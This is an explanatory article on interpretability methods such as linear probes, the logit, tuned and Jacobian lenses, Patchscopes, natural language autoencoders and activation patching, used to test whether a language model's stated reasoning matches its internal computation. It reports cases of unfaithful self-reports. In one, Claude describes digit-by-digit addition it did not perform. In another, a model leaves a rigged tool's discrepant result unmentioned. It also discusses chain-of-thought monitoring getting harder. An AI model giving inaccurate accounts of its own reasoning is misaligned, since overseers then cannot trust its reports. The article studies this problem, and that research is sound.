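# Probing intermediate variables to check a model's stated reasoning against its internal computation

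## What is compared when stated reasoning is checked against hidden states

The reasons a language model writes for its answer may not match the computation that produced the answer. Some questions require an intermediate step, such as working out which country a city belongs to before naming that country's capital. To check the stated reasoning, researchers can search the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, for the result of that step and compare what they find with what the model wrote.

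Many people assume that a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation. Yuan (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describes an "implicit contract" in which readers who see a model write "3 × 5 = 15" assume that it computed this and will build on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to help sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on written reasoning. They estimated that 21.7% of the papers based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that written reasoning matches internal computation.

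### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes by predicting one token at a time. The models behind today's assistants are mostly transformers. A transformer turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. (Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that researchers often study, has 28.) In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens. A second module, the multi-layer perceptron, then transforms what is there and often supplies remembered facts. Both modules add their output to the vector and overwrite nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, express this as a sum. In simplified notation, and leaving out some rescaling, it is:

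hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention module and the perceptron of layer k add to it. The result, hₙ, is the hidden state (also called the residual stream) at that token after layer n. Because layers only add to the hidden state, information can remain there even if no later layer uses it. At the end of the prompt, the model uses its last hidden state to predict the next token.

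### The country that nobody writes

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". When X is Lyon, the right answer is Paris. The obvious way to reach it is to first identify the country, France, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. France is an intermediate variable, meaning a value that a multi-step task needs on the way to its answer.

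A two-hop question needs two facts in sequence. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) calls the item that links them the bridge entity. In its example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon.

A model may skip the middle step of a task. Lyon and Paris often appear together in text, so a model could have learned the association directly. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) treats such a shortcut as possible whenever a model can answer correctly with part of the question missing, such as the first entity or the first relation.

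### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so if the model writes "Lyon is in France", later computation can get "France" from the text.

Some tasks require a model to reason through the text it writes. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass at some point through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. They add that other relevant reasoning may stay out of the text.

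The Lyon question is not hard enough for that argument to apply, since Qwen2.5-7B can answer it directly. A chain would be optional here and may not contribute to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain and one direct. A model can use both at once. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the extreme case of a system that does not reason through chains at all, so any chain that someone generates plays no role.

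An after-the-fact explanation is a model's account, written after it has answered, of how it reached the answer. The explanation cannot have produced the answer, but it may still describe the method accurately. To check it, researchers need the hidden states from the run that led to the answer. To check a chain of thought, they also need the states at the chain's own tokens, where finding France is expected if the model has just written "France".

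### Faithful, plausible and correct

Stated reasoning is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an interpretation of the prediction, and believes the interpretation is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case here, because the judge will act on it.

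Faithfulness also differs from correctness. Suppose a model writes that Lyon is in France and that the capital of France is Paris. Both statements are true, but they don't describe what the model did if it answered from a memorised link between Lyon and Paris. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that explanations in general can be true without being faithful. Stated reasoning can also be faithful but wrong, as when a model places Lyon in Belgium, answers "Brussels" for that reason, and writes down that reasoning.

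*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* offers a more exact standard. In it, Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning a simplified model that gets the important causes and their relations right. They break this down into four requirements:

- Each step must matter to the answer. If "Lyon is in France" could become "Lyon is not in France" with no effect on the answer, the step was irrelevant.
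- The answer must depend on the reasoning, and not on something else such as a hint in the prompt.
- The account must include every critical cause, though it need not list every internal operation.
- The reasoning should be sound.

The paper calls the four requirements jointly necessary, but it also grants that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. The Brussels case suggests that the looser reading is right.

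### Present, used, and computed at a certain point

A researcher who reports having found France inside the model could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the value is present, meaning that it can be recovered from the hidden state. To show this, it is enough to collect hidden states for many cities, fit a simple readout such as a probe, and check whether it predicts the right country for new cities. Merin averaged the states for each country and assigned other states to the nearest average. At the last prompt token, this gave the right country in 92 to 100% of cases from layer 12 on.

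To show that a model uses a value, researchers have to change the value and see whether the answer changes. Merin used a technique called patching, replacing the hidden state at the city's last token with the state from a prompt about a city in another country. In 82 to 84% of prompts, the answer changed to the other country's capital. A whole hidden state encodes the city's name as well as its country, so Merin also exchanged only the part that encodes the country, after removing directions tied to the name. That changed the answer in 79% of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, where the country was easy to recover, neither exchange had any effect through the layers tested. These results come from one model and one form of question, but one case is enough to show that a value can be present in a hidden state without being used there.

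*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), which studied sentence properties such as verb tense, distinguished the information a representation encodes from the information a model relies on. This distinction is harder to apply than to state. Yuan trained probes on hidden states to predict whether a chain of thought would go wrong, and they could do so from the first step, before any error appeared in the text. When he patched states from correct runs into the faulty ones, the output lost all coherence and accuracy fell to zero. He concludes that the error signal is diagnostic and not causal. But a patch that wrecks the output gives little evidence about whether the model was using the signal. Merin's null result is more informative because the same patch, a few tokens earlier, changed the answer cleanly.

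The hardest claim to establish is that the model computed the value at a certain point. A readout may identify a city's country only because the hidden state carries the city's name and the readout has learned which names go with which countries. Ruling this out requires showing that the state holds more than traces of the question. There is some evidence of this for the country, since removing the directions tied to the city's name left 99% of the component representing the country intact.

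Establishing when a model computed a value also requires showing that the value was missing earlier, and a probe's failure to find it is weak evidence of that. Merin demonstrated this even for a digit copied from an arithmetic word problem. He made ten versions of each question that differed only in that digit, so any later difference between their hidden states had to come from it. A probe that compared the ten versions identified the digit at the last token of the prompt with an average accuracy of 79 to 88% in three of the four models he tested, and higher in the fourth. A standard probe, which is given one question at a time, reached 12 to 27%, where guessing gives 10%. With about 45,000 training questions, the best standard probe reached 52%. The standard probes therefore often missed a digit that was present in the hidden states. When a probe first succeeds at some layer, researchers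 can conclude that the value was present by then, but the value may have arrived earlier.

Timing matters a lot for a chain of thought. If the model was already using its representation of France before it started writing, the sentence about France may report a computation that was already finished. If that representation formed only as the model wrote, the chain was probably part of the computation.

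### What a cross-check can show

Setting what the model wrote beside what it used gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | In the Lyon example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and used | The model writes that Lyon is in France, and changing the hidden country changes the answer | The account is right about this step |
| Stated but not used | The model writes that Lyon is in France, but the answer came straight from the link between Lyon and Paris | The account is unfaithful on this step |
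| Used but not stated | The model gives no country, but changing the hidden country changes the answer | The account leaves out a cause |
| Neither | The model gives no country, and the answer did not depend on one | Nothing against the account, which may describe another route correctly |

Agreement in the top row can be weak evidence that the model's stated reasoning draws on its internal computation. Almost anyone would explain the answer by going through the country, so a model that only imitates human explanations will be right whenever its computation happens to go through the country too.

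*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a verbal explanation is compressed and cannot be expected to mention every influence on the answer, so some apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared internal features in direct answers with those in answers that followed a chain of thought. They removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The chain never mentioned some of the features that mattered most. An omission is harmless if the chain only skips an intermediate value such as France, but serious if it leaves out a hint that supplied the answer.

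Most of the difficulty is in the second row, because researchers seldom observe "not used" directly. Often they know only that the model wrote "France" and a search of the hidden states did not find it. The search may have covered the wrong layer or token, or the readout may have been too weak, as it was for Merin's copied digit. Even an intervention that leaves the answer unchanged can mislead, because a second copy of the information or an alternative pathway may preserve the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues warn in their survey.

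Evidence against a model's stated reasoning is stronger when researchers find a mechanism the model used than when they only fail to find the one it described. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. As Barez and colleagues recount it, the model combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table, with entries such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Finding one route does not rule out a second alongside it, so the evidence that the explanation left something out is stronger than the evidence that the steps it described never happened.

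Auditors want such checks because they already rely on what models write. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that developers now commonly have one language model review another's actions, its chain of thought or both. They also report that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI link better base models to better reasoning without a written chain of thought in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

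Measuring a model's hidden states could show auditors where its written account is wrong, provided the measurement is correct. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that nobody can see a model's decision process directly, so researchers judge faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Probes and patches are also proxies, so researchers need to justify treating their results as ground truth before using them to judge whether the model's account is right.

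## Reading intermediate results out of hidden states

The numbers in a hidden state are unlabeled, so researchers have to translate them into something readable, such as the name of a country, a list of words or a sentence. If they make a wrong assumption about how the model stores information, they can miss a stored value or report one that the hidden state doesn't contain.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen variable from hidden states. To build one for the country in the Lyon question, researchers take four steps:

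1. They write questions about many cities and label each question with the right country.
2. They run the model on every question and record the hidden state h at one layer and one token.
3. They fit a matrix W and a vector b so that softmax(Wh + b) gives the right country a high probability. (Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.)
4. They test the probe on cities that were not in the training set and compare its accuracy with guessing.

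The last step matters because a probe has so many adjustable numbers that it can memorise its training examples. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it may miss a country that the model stores in a more complicated form.

The researcher also has to choose the variable and its possible values in advance. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, note that this is hard when the values are unknown or very numerous. A probe for countries always outputs a country, even if the model got from "Lyon" to "Paris" without using the country as an intermediate step.

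The wording of the training questions can also mislead a probe. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in an Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each intermediate value, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that pointed to it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all the intermediate values. The result should reflect the value more than the wording of any one prompt.

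### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens needs no labels, because it describes a hidden state in the model's own vocabulary. At the end of its computation, a model rescales its last hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix, W_U, that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same operations to the hidden state h of an earlier layer:

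logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state to get a probability for each token. Researchers then read off the most probable tokens, which show what the model would predict if none of the remaining layers added anything.

The logit lens assumes that earlier layers encode information in the same way as the last one. This is roughly true of layers near the end of the model but less true of earlier ones. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the intermediate variable is the spider. At layer 15 and just above it, the logit lens gave words that could merely continue the sentence, such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only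 after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, translates the hidden state before it applies the output layer. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix A and a vector b on a large body of text, so that the translated state leads to the same prediction as the model's last hidden state:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Ghandeharioun and colleagues' version fits A and b by linear regression, minimising the squared distance between Ah + b and the last hidden state.

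The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from its hidden states, which makes it good at predicting that output but poor at finding intermediate results. Suppose a hidden state represents France and a request for a capital. Such states usually lead to the answer "Paris", so the lens can learn to map them to "Paris" even at a layer where the model has not yet computed the answer.

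Gurnee and colleagues observed this skipping ahead in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found that in early layers A hardly changed the hidden state. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from b, which is the same for every prompt. The better predictions in those layers therefore don't show what the model has worked out from a particular question.

### The Jacobian lens

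Gurnee and colleagues propose a lens that translates a hidden state according to its effects. They take the hidden state at a token t and calculate how a very small change in it would alter the model's final hidden states, both at t and at every later token t′. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. They average it over many tokens in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

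J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over passages, tokens t and tokens t′ ≥ t

Each layer has its own J, and the lens applies it before the output layer:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

The result ranks tokens by how strongly such a state would, on average, push the model towards outputting them now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the state unchanged.

Averaging the Jacobian over unrelated texts keeps mainly the general meaning of a hidden state. In the Lyon prompt, a representation of France pushes the model towards saying "Paris", but in other texts the same representation leads it to say "France", "French" or something else. A Jacobian from the Lyon prompt alone would mix the state's general meaning with how the model uses it in that prompt. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier averaged Jacobians to map a subject to one attribute, such as Miles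 Davis to the trumpet.

On the Gemma prompt about webs, the Jacobian lens listed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the spider appeared in the logit lens output. At layer 25, the Jacobian lens list shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

In each layer, the lens assigns every token a direction, which Gurnee and colleagues call its J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors could match almost any state. To get a meaningful description, they limit each combination to a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space is the set of all states that such combinations can produce.

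In the layers measured, the J-space part of a hidden state accounted for at most 10% of the variation between states, beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* cautions that variation does not measure information, so this figure does not mean that the lens misses nine-tenths of what a state encodes. Gurnee and colleagues argue, from experiments in which they exchanged J-lens vectors, that multi-step reasoning depends mostly on this small part.

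### Comparing the three lenses

One of their test questions has Mars as its intermediate value and "red" as its answer. The three lenses gave quite different readings. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, so layer 58 is 58% of the way through the model.)

| Lens | What it does to h before the output layer | Readings on the Mars question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
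| Tuned lens | Applies a map fitted to predict the output, Ah + b | "red" from layer 38 on |
| Jacobian lens | Applies the average effect on present and later output, Jh | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

A broader comparison used six sets of prompts, including two-hop questions, sums, rhymes and questions in other languages. Each prompt required a known intermediate value that was neither in the prompt's text nor the predicted output. A lens succeeded if it ranked that value among its top k tokens at any layer, and the comparison scored each lens at many values of k.

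The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions but substantial on sums, rhymes and other languages. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in two of the sets, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. Even a Jacobian lens computed from ten passages beat the other two lenses.

The ranking reverses if the aim is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is then best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than the plain logit lens through most of the model. A lens that predicts the output well may therefore not be good for checking stated reasoning, which requires information about what came before the output.

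However, the comparison measures how often a lens finds a value that the model should be computing, but not how often it lists a value the model doesn't use. Each lens also gets many chances to succeed, because a hit at any layer counts. An auditor who doesn't know the right intermediate value would have to decide which words to believe in a long list drawn from dozens of layers.

### Values that the Jacobian lens misses

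The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens. On a question whose intermediate value was photosynthesis, its closest result was the fragment "phot". To identify longer concepts as well, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens". They had Claude write short passages that led up to each of about 12,700 common words without using the word. They then averaged the hidden states at the point where the word would come next, and corrected for what those averages had in common.

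On 126 questions with intermediate values of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens did much worse as the values got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate value.

Early layers are another blind spot for the Jacobian lens, whose readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens cannot read what is there. The second explanation is a serious possibility because J describes the link between a layer and the end of the model, and early layers are furthest from the end.

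A model can use a value that never appears in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 text with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines at about the right column, which requires keeping track of their length, yet the lens showed no numbers. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty places in the same passage, and the model answered "46". The pattern held across eleven passages.

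Even a correct list leaves out how its words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a spider with eight legs or the legs of eight spiders. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. An outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work publicly judged the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses about what a model is doing, but less useful for confirming them. He also wanted more data on its false positive rate.

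### Descriptions in sentences

Patchscopes, the method of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, uses a language model's own ability to write. Researchers run the model on the original question and copy the hidden state h at one layer and token. They then run it on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X". At a chosen layer of this second run, they replace the placeholder's hidden state with the copied one:

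h_X ← f(h)

The function f can leave h as it is or adapt it to a different model. The model then generates text that serves as a description of h.

Patchscopes works in early layers, where the logit lens mostly fails. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used it to follow the last token of "Alexander the Great" through the layers. The model's descriptions of the token first referred to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander the Great. Patchscopes needed no training data, yet it clearly beat probes on six of twelve tasks of reading out facts and common-sense attributes, and did about as well on five.

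In the second run, the model can add information that was not in the copied state. If the state represents only France, a model asked for facts about it may well mention Paris. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The method guarantees that nothing else from the original prompt enters the second run, but not that everything in the description was already in the state.

Natural language autoencoders go further and train models for the task. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, another Anthropic study, start with two copies of the model that they want to examine. One copy, the verbalizer V, receives a hidden state in place of a token and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training reduces the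 average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt state:

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the passages the hidden states came from. After the main training, the rebuilt states captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered this share only slightly, which suggests that the two copies had not developed a secret code.

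The descriptions contain invented details. One description of a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. The loss may explain why invented details persist. The title of the wrong Korean chronicle still points the reconstructor towards roughly the right state, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove it.

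This makes it harder to check intermediate variables, which are usually specific. A description that mentions France might come from a state that represents Belgium. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur at several nearby tokens are more often true, and they recommend confirming important claims by other means. They measured accuracy only for claims about the input text, which they could check, and not for claims about what the model was computing.

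In one case that does concern an intermediate result, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it used the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, an approximate map of which internal features influenced which others. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they influenced the reported answer more than the tool's result did.

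Descriptions and lenses can also give conflicting results. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a user who wrote in English and mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before the word "vodka". Gurnee and colleagues looked for Russian-related words at the same tokens with the Jacobian lens, at a single layer, and found none. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the lens probably missed information about Russian at those earlier tokens.

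### The order in which values become readable

If France becomes readable at an earlier layer than Paris, the model may have worked out France first and then used it to find Paris, but the order alone doesn't establish this. In the clearest example of such an order, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42.

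They tracked the rank of all three numbers in the Jacobian lens at the last token of the prompt. None was readable in the first third of the model, and then all three rose together. Their ranks diverged at around layer 71 on the 100-point scale, where 21 ranked first. The number 42 ranked first about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the last few layers.

To test this order without the lens, they took the average difference between hidden states from prompts in which the first result was 21 and prompts in which it was another number, then added this difference at one layer at a time. Adding it around layer 71 changed the model's answer to the one the new number implied, while adding it earlier or later had no effect. The same procedure worked for 42 around layer 79 and for 49 only near the end, so both methods give the same order.

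The lens still did not show every operation. When Gurnee and colleagues analysed the same sum in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found "doubled" among the readings but never the number 2 as a separate item. Only the result of the first addition, 21, appeared. The chain of thought "4 + 17 = 21, and 21 × 2 = 42" would match the results in the readings, but the lens could not confirm how the model obtained 21.

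Results are less orderly for questions about facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions that need two, three or four facts in sequence. They kept only the questions for which a model got both the final answer and each individual fact right. They then used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable, both at the last token of the question's subject and at the last token of the whole question.

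In Llama 3, the final answer to four-hop questions became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this a layer-order inversion. A later layer's result cannot reach an earlier layer, so if these readings are taken at face value, the early answer cannot have come from the bridge entity at the subject.

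Whether the inversion appears depends on how Liu and colleagues measure it. They report no inversion for two-hop questions, where the averages follow the expected order. But when they count individual questions, they find an inversion in 37% of the two-hop cases in which both entities were readable, compared with 46% for three hops and 70% for four. GPT-J's four-hop averages show no inversion, with the first bridge entity appearing at layer 5.4 and the answer at 9.5.

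Descriptions from early layers can also be noisy, mentioning common places by chance. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of descriptions least similar to the question, the gap in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. When they applied the same cut within each question, the gap was 0.8 layers.

An early reading of the answer also has several possible explanations, which the order of readings cannot distinguish. Patchscopes may complete part of the reasoning in its second run, so the answer appears in the description before it is in the hidden state. The bridge entity may be present earlier than the method can detect it, or at a token between the two that Liu and colleagues examined. Or the model may really have reached the answer by a direct association.

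The opposite order is inconclusive too. If the bridge entity becomes readable first, the model may have computed it alongside an answer that it reached by another route. The apparent order also depends on the threshold for counting a value as readable. In the arithmetic example, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at different points, but they might have seemed to arrive together if judged by when each first became faintly readable.

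Liu and colleagues favour the direct association as an explanation. They propose that early layers recall many facts related to the question, including some that belong to later hops, and that attention in deeper layers selects the one that answers it. Recall can happen at every token, so at the last token the model may recall the answer from the accumulated context before it has identified every bridge entity. They compare this early recall to an intuition that can influence the final choice. If so, a step-by-step route is the most probable path through the model, but not the only one.

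They tested the idea by replacing individual hidden states with states from a run in which they had added noise to the subject of the question. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing states at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the effect at the last tokens was much weaker than at the subject. The inversion is clearest in Llama 3, where these early states seem to matter less, so some of its early answers may be readable without contributing much to its output. The order in the arithmetic example is better supported, because changing each number redirected the answer at the same layers where that number had been readable with the lens.

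## Changing an intermediate result to see whether the answer follows

A readout may show that a hidden state represents a spider, but not that the model uses this representation to work out how many legs the animal has. To test this, researchers keep the question the same and replace the spider representation inside the model with that of another animal. If the model uses the representation to reach its answer, it should now give the new animal's number of legs.

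### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces a hidden state, or part of one, with that from another run of the same model. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where the intermediate variable is the spider and the answer is 8. An experiment could go like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt and confirm that it answers 8. This is the clean run.
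2. Run it on a partner prompt with a different intermediate value, such as "The number of legs on the animal that builds anthills is", and record the hidden states. The answer here is 6.
3. Choose a layer and a token, and predict the result. If the model uses the animal represented there, exchanging the spider for the ant should turn 8 into 6.
4. Run the model on the first prompt again, but overwrite the hidden state at the chosen place with the one from the partner run. The later layers then continue from the altered state.
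5. Compare the new answer with the prediction.

Patching often shifts the model's preference without changing its top answer, so researchers also need a graded measure. If m is the model's score for "6" minus its score for "8", they can calculate:

effect = (m_patched − m_clean) / (m_partner − m_clean)

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the model's preference for 6, and an effect of 1 means the model now prefers 6 as strongly as it did on the partner prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends this division by the gap between the two runs.

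Predicting a specific answer makes the test much stricter, because almost any damage to a hidden state can stop a model from answering 8, but damage alone would rarely make it answer 6.

Two controls help interpret the result of an edit. The first is to replace the whole hidden state, which shows roughly how much any change at that location can affect the answer. If this has no effect, the failure of a smaller edit there is little evidence against the edit. The second is to add a random direction of the same size as the edit, which shows how much disturbance alone changes the answer.

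The result also depends on the partner prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch can only locate information that differs between the two prompts. Exchanging states between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" shows where the model represents the landmark, while exchanging them between an English sentence and its Italian translation shows where it represents the language. Both prompts about legs ask for a number of legs, so patching between them can't reveal where the model represents "legs".

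Some researchers, including Liu and colleagues in their tests of early answers, add noise to the original prompt instead of using a partner prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that both the method of corrupting a prompt and the choice of measure could change the conclusions. It also found tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into states unlike its normal ones.

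A patch that turns 8 into 6 shows that the information at that place is enough to redirect the answer, but the model may still have other routes to it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough. If a model can reach the answer through the spider or through a memorised link between webs and the number 8, changing one route may leave the other working. Some components become active only when researchers disrupt others. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, and the remaining loss is usually large enough to detect.

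### How much of the state to exchange

A large patch is likely to include the intermediate value, but also other information that could explain the result. A small patch includes less of this other information but may miss part of the value.

| What researchers exchange | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | Everything at the token "webs" | It may also carry the wording of the partner prompt, or an answer that the model has already computed |
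| A subspace, meaning a chosen set of directions | Merin's exchange of the part that encodes a country | It can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use |
| The directions of single concepts | "Spider" and "ant" | The model may represent the animal partly or wholly in other directions |

To exchange single concepts, Gurnee and colleagues use the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to words. They place the two vectors side by side in a matrix, V = [v_spider v_ant], and calculate how much of each the hidden state h contains:

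c = V⁺h

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It gives the two amounts whose combination comes closest to h, which avoids counting twice whatever the two vectors have in common. The swap then exchanges these amounts:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here σ swaps the two numbers in c. If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", then after the swap it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", so h′ = h − 4v_spider + 4v_ant. The part of h perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. The swap needs no partner run, because the lens supplies both directions.

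### From eight legs to six

When Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token of the prompt about webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer.

The method also worked on plans and across languages. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" in the plan made the line end with "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it. In another prompt, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese. Swapping the intermediate English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed its answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

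Gurnee and colleagues ran a broader test on 50 two-hop prompts with known intermediate values. They swapped each value for a random one from the same category and counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the new value became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

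Vectors from their template lens also let Gurnee and colleagues swap names longer than one token. In one example, the model had to give the nationality of the composer of the ballets *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Its answer changed from "Russian" to "German" when they swapped the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports an independent replication of some of these findings on an open-weight model, in a set of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of models that pass hidden states through the same layers repeatedly, reran the experiments on three models. Two-hop swaps succeeded in 52%, 29% and 6% of trials, so the original success rates do not carry over to every model.

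### Whether the swap carries the answer with it

Texts about spiders often mention eight legs, so the "spider" direction might partly encode "8" and the "ant" direction "6". Swapping the directions would then insert the answer directly, and the result would not show that the model used the animal to find the number of legs.

To test whether the animal swap worked through a hidden copy of the answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate values or the answers over different ranges of layers. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the swap of intermediate values took effect a median of about 17% earlier. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate value before it has computed the answer.

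Arithmetic gives even clearer evidence, because the same number should have different effects at different steps. Gurnee and colleagues returned to the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49, with its intermediate results 21 and 42, and made these swaps on Sonnet 4.5:

- Swapping 42 for 63 made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7.
- Swapping 21 for 63 made 133 the top answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7.
- Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" made 70 the top answer, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

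The model applied the remaining steps of the sum to whatever value it received. If the direction for 63 simply produced a fixed answer, the first two cases should have given the same answer, but they didn't. However, swapping the inputs 4 and 17 had almost no effect, probably because the model performs the first addition outside the part of the hidden state that the lens can read.

### Which part of the representation matters

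The swaps show that lens directions can redirect an answer, but the model might also represent the same value elsewhere and use that representation just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took the averaged vectors they had built for intermediate values without the lens. They split each vector into its J-space part, here a combination of 25 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variation in the vector.

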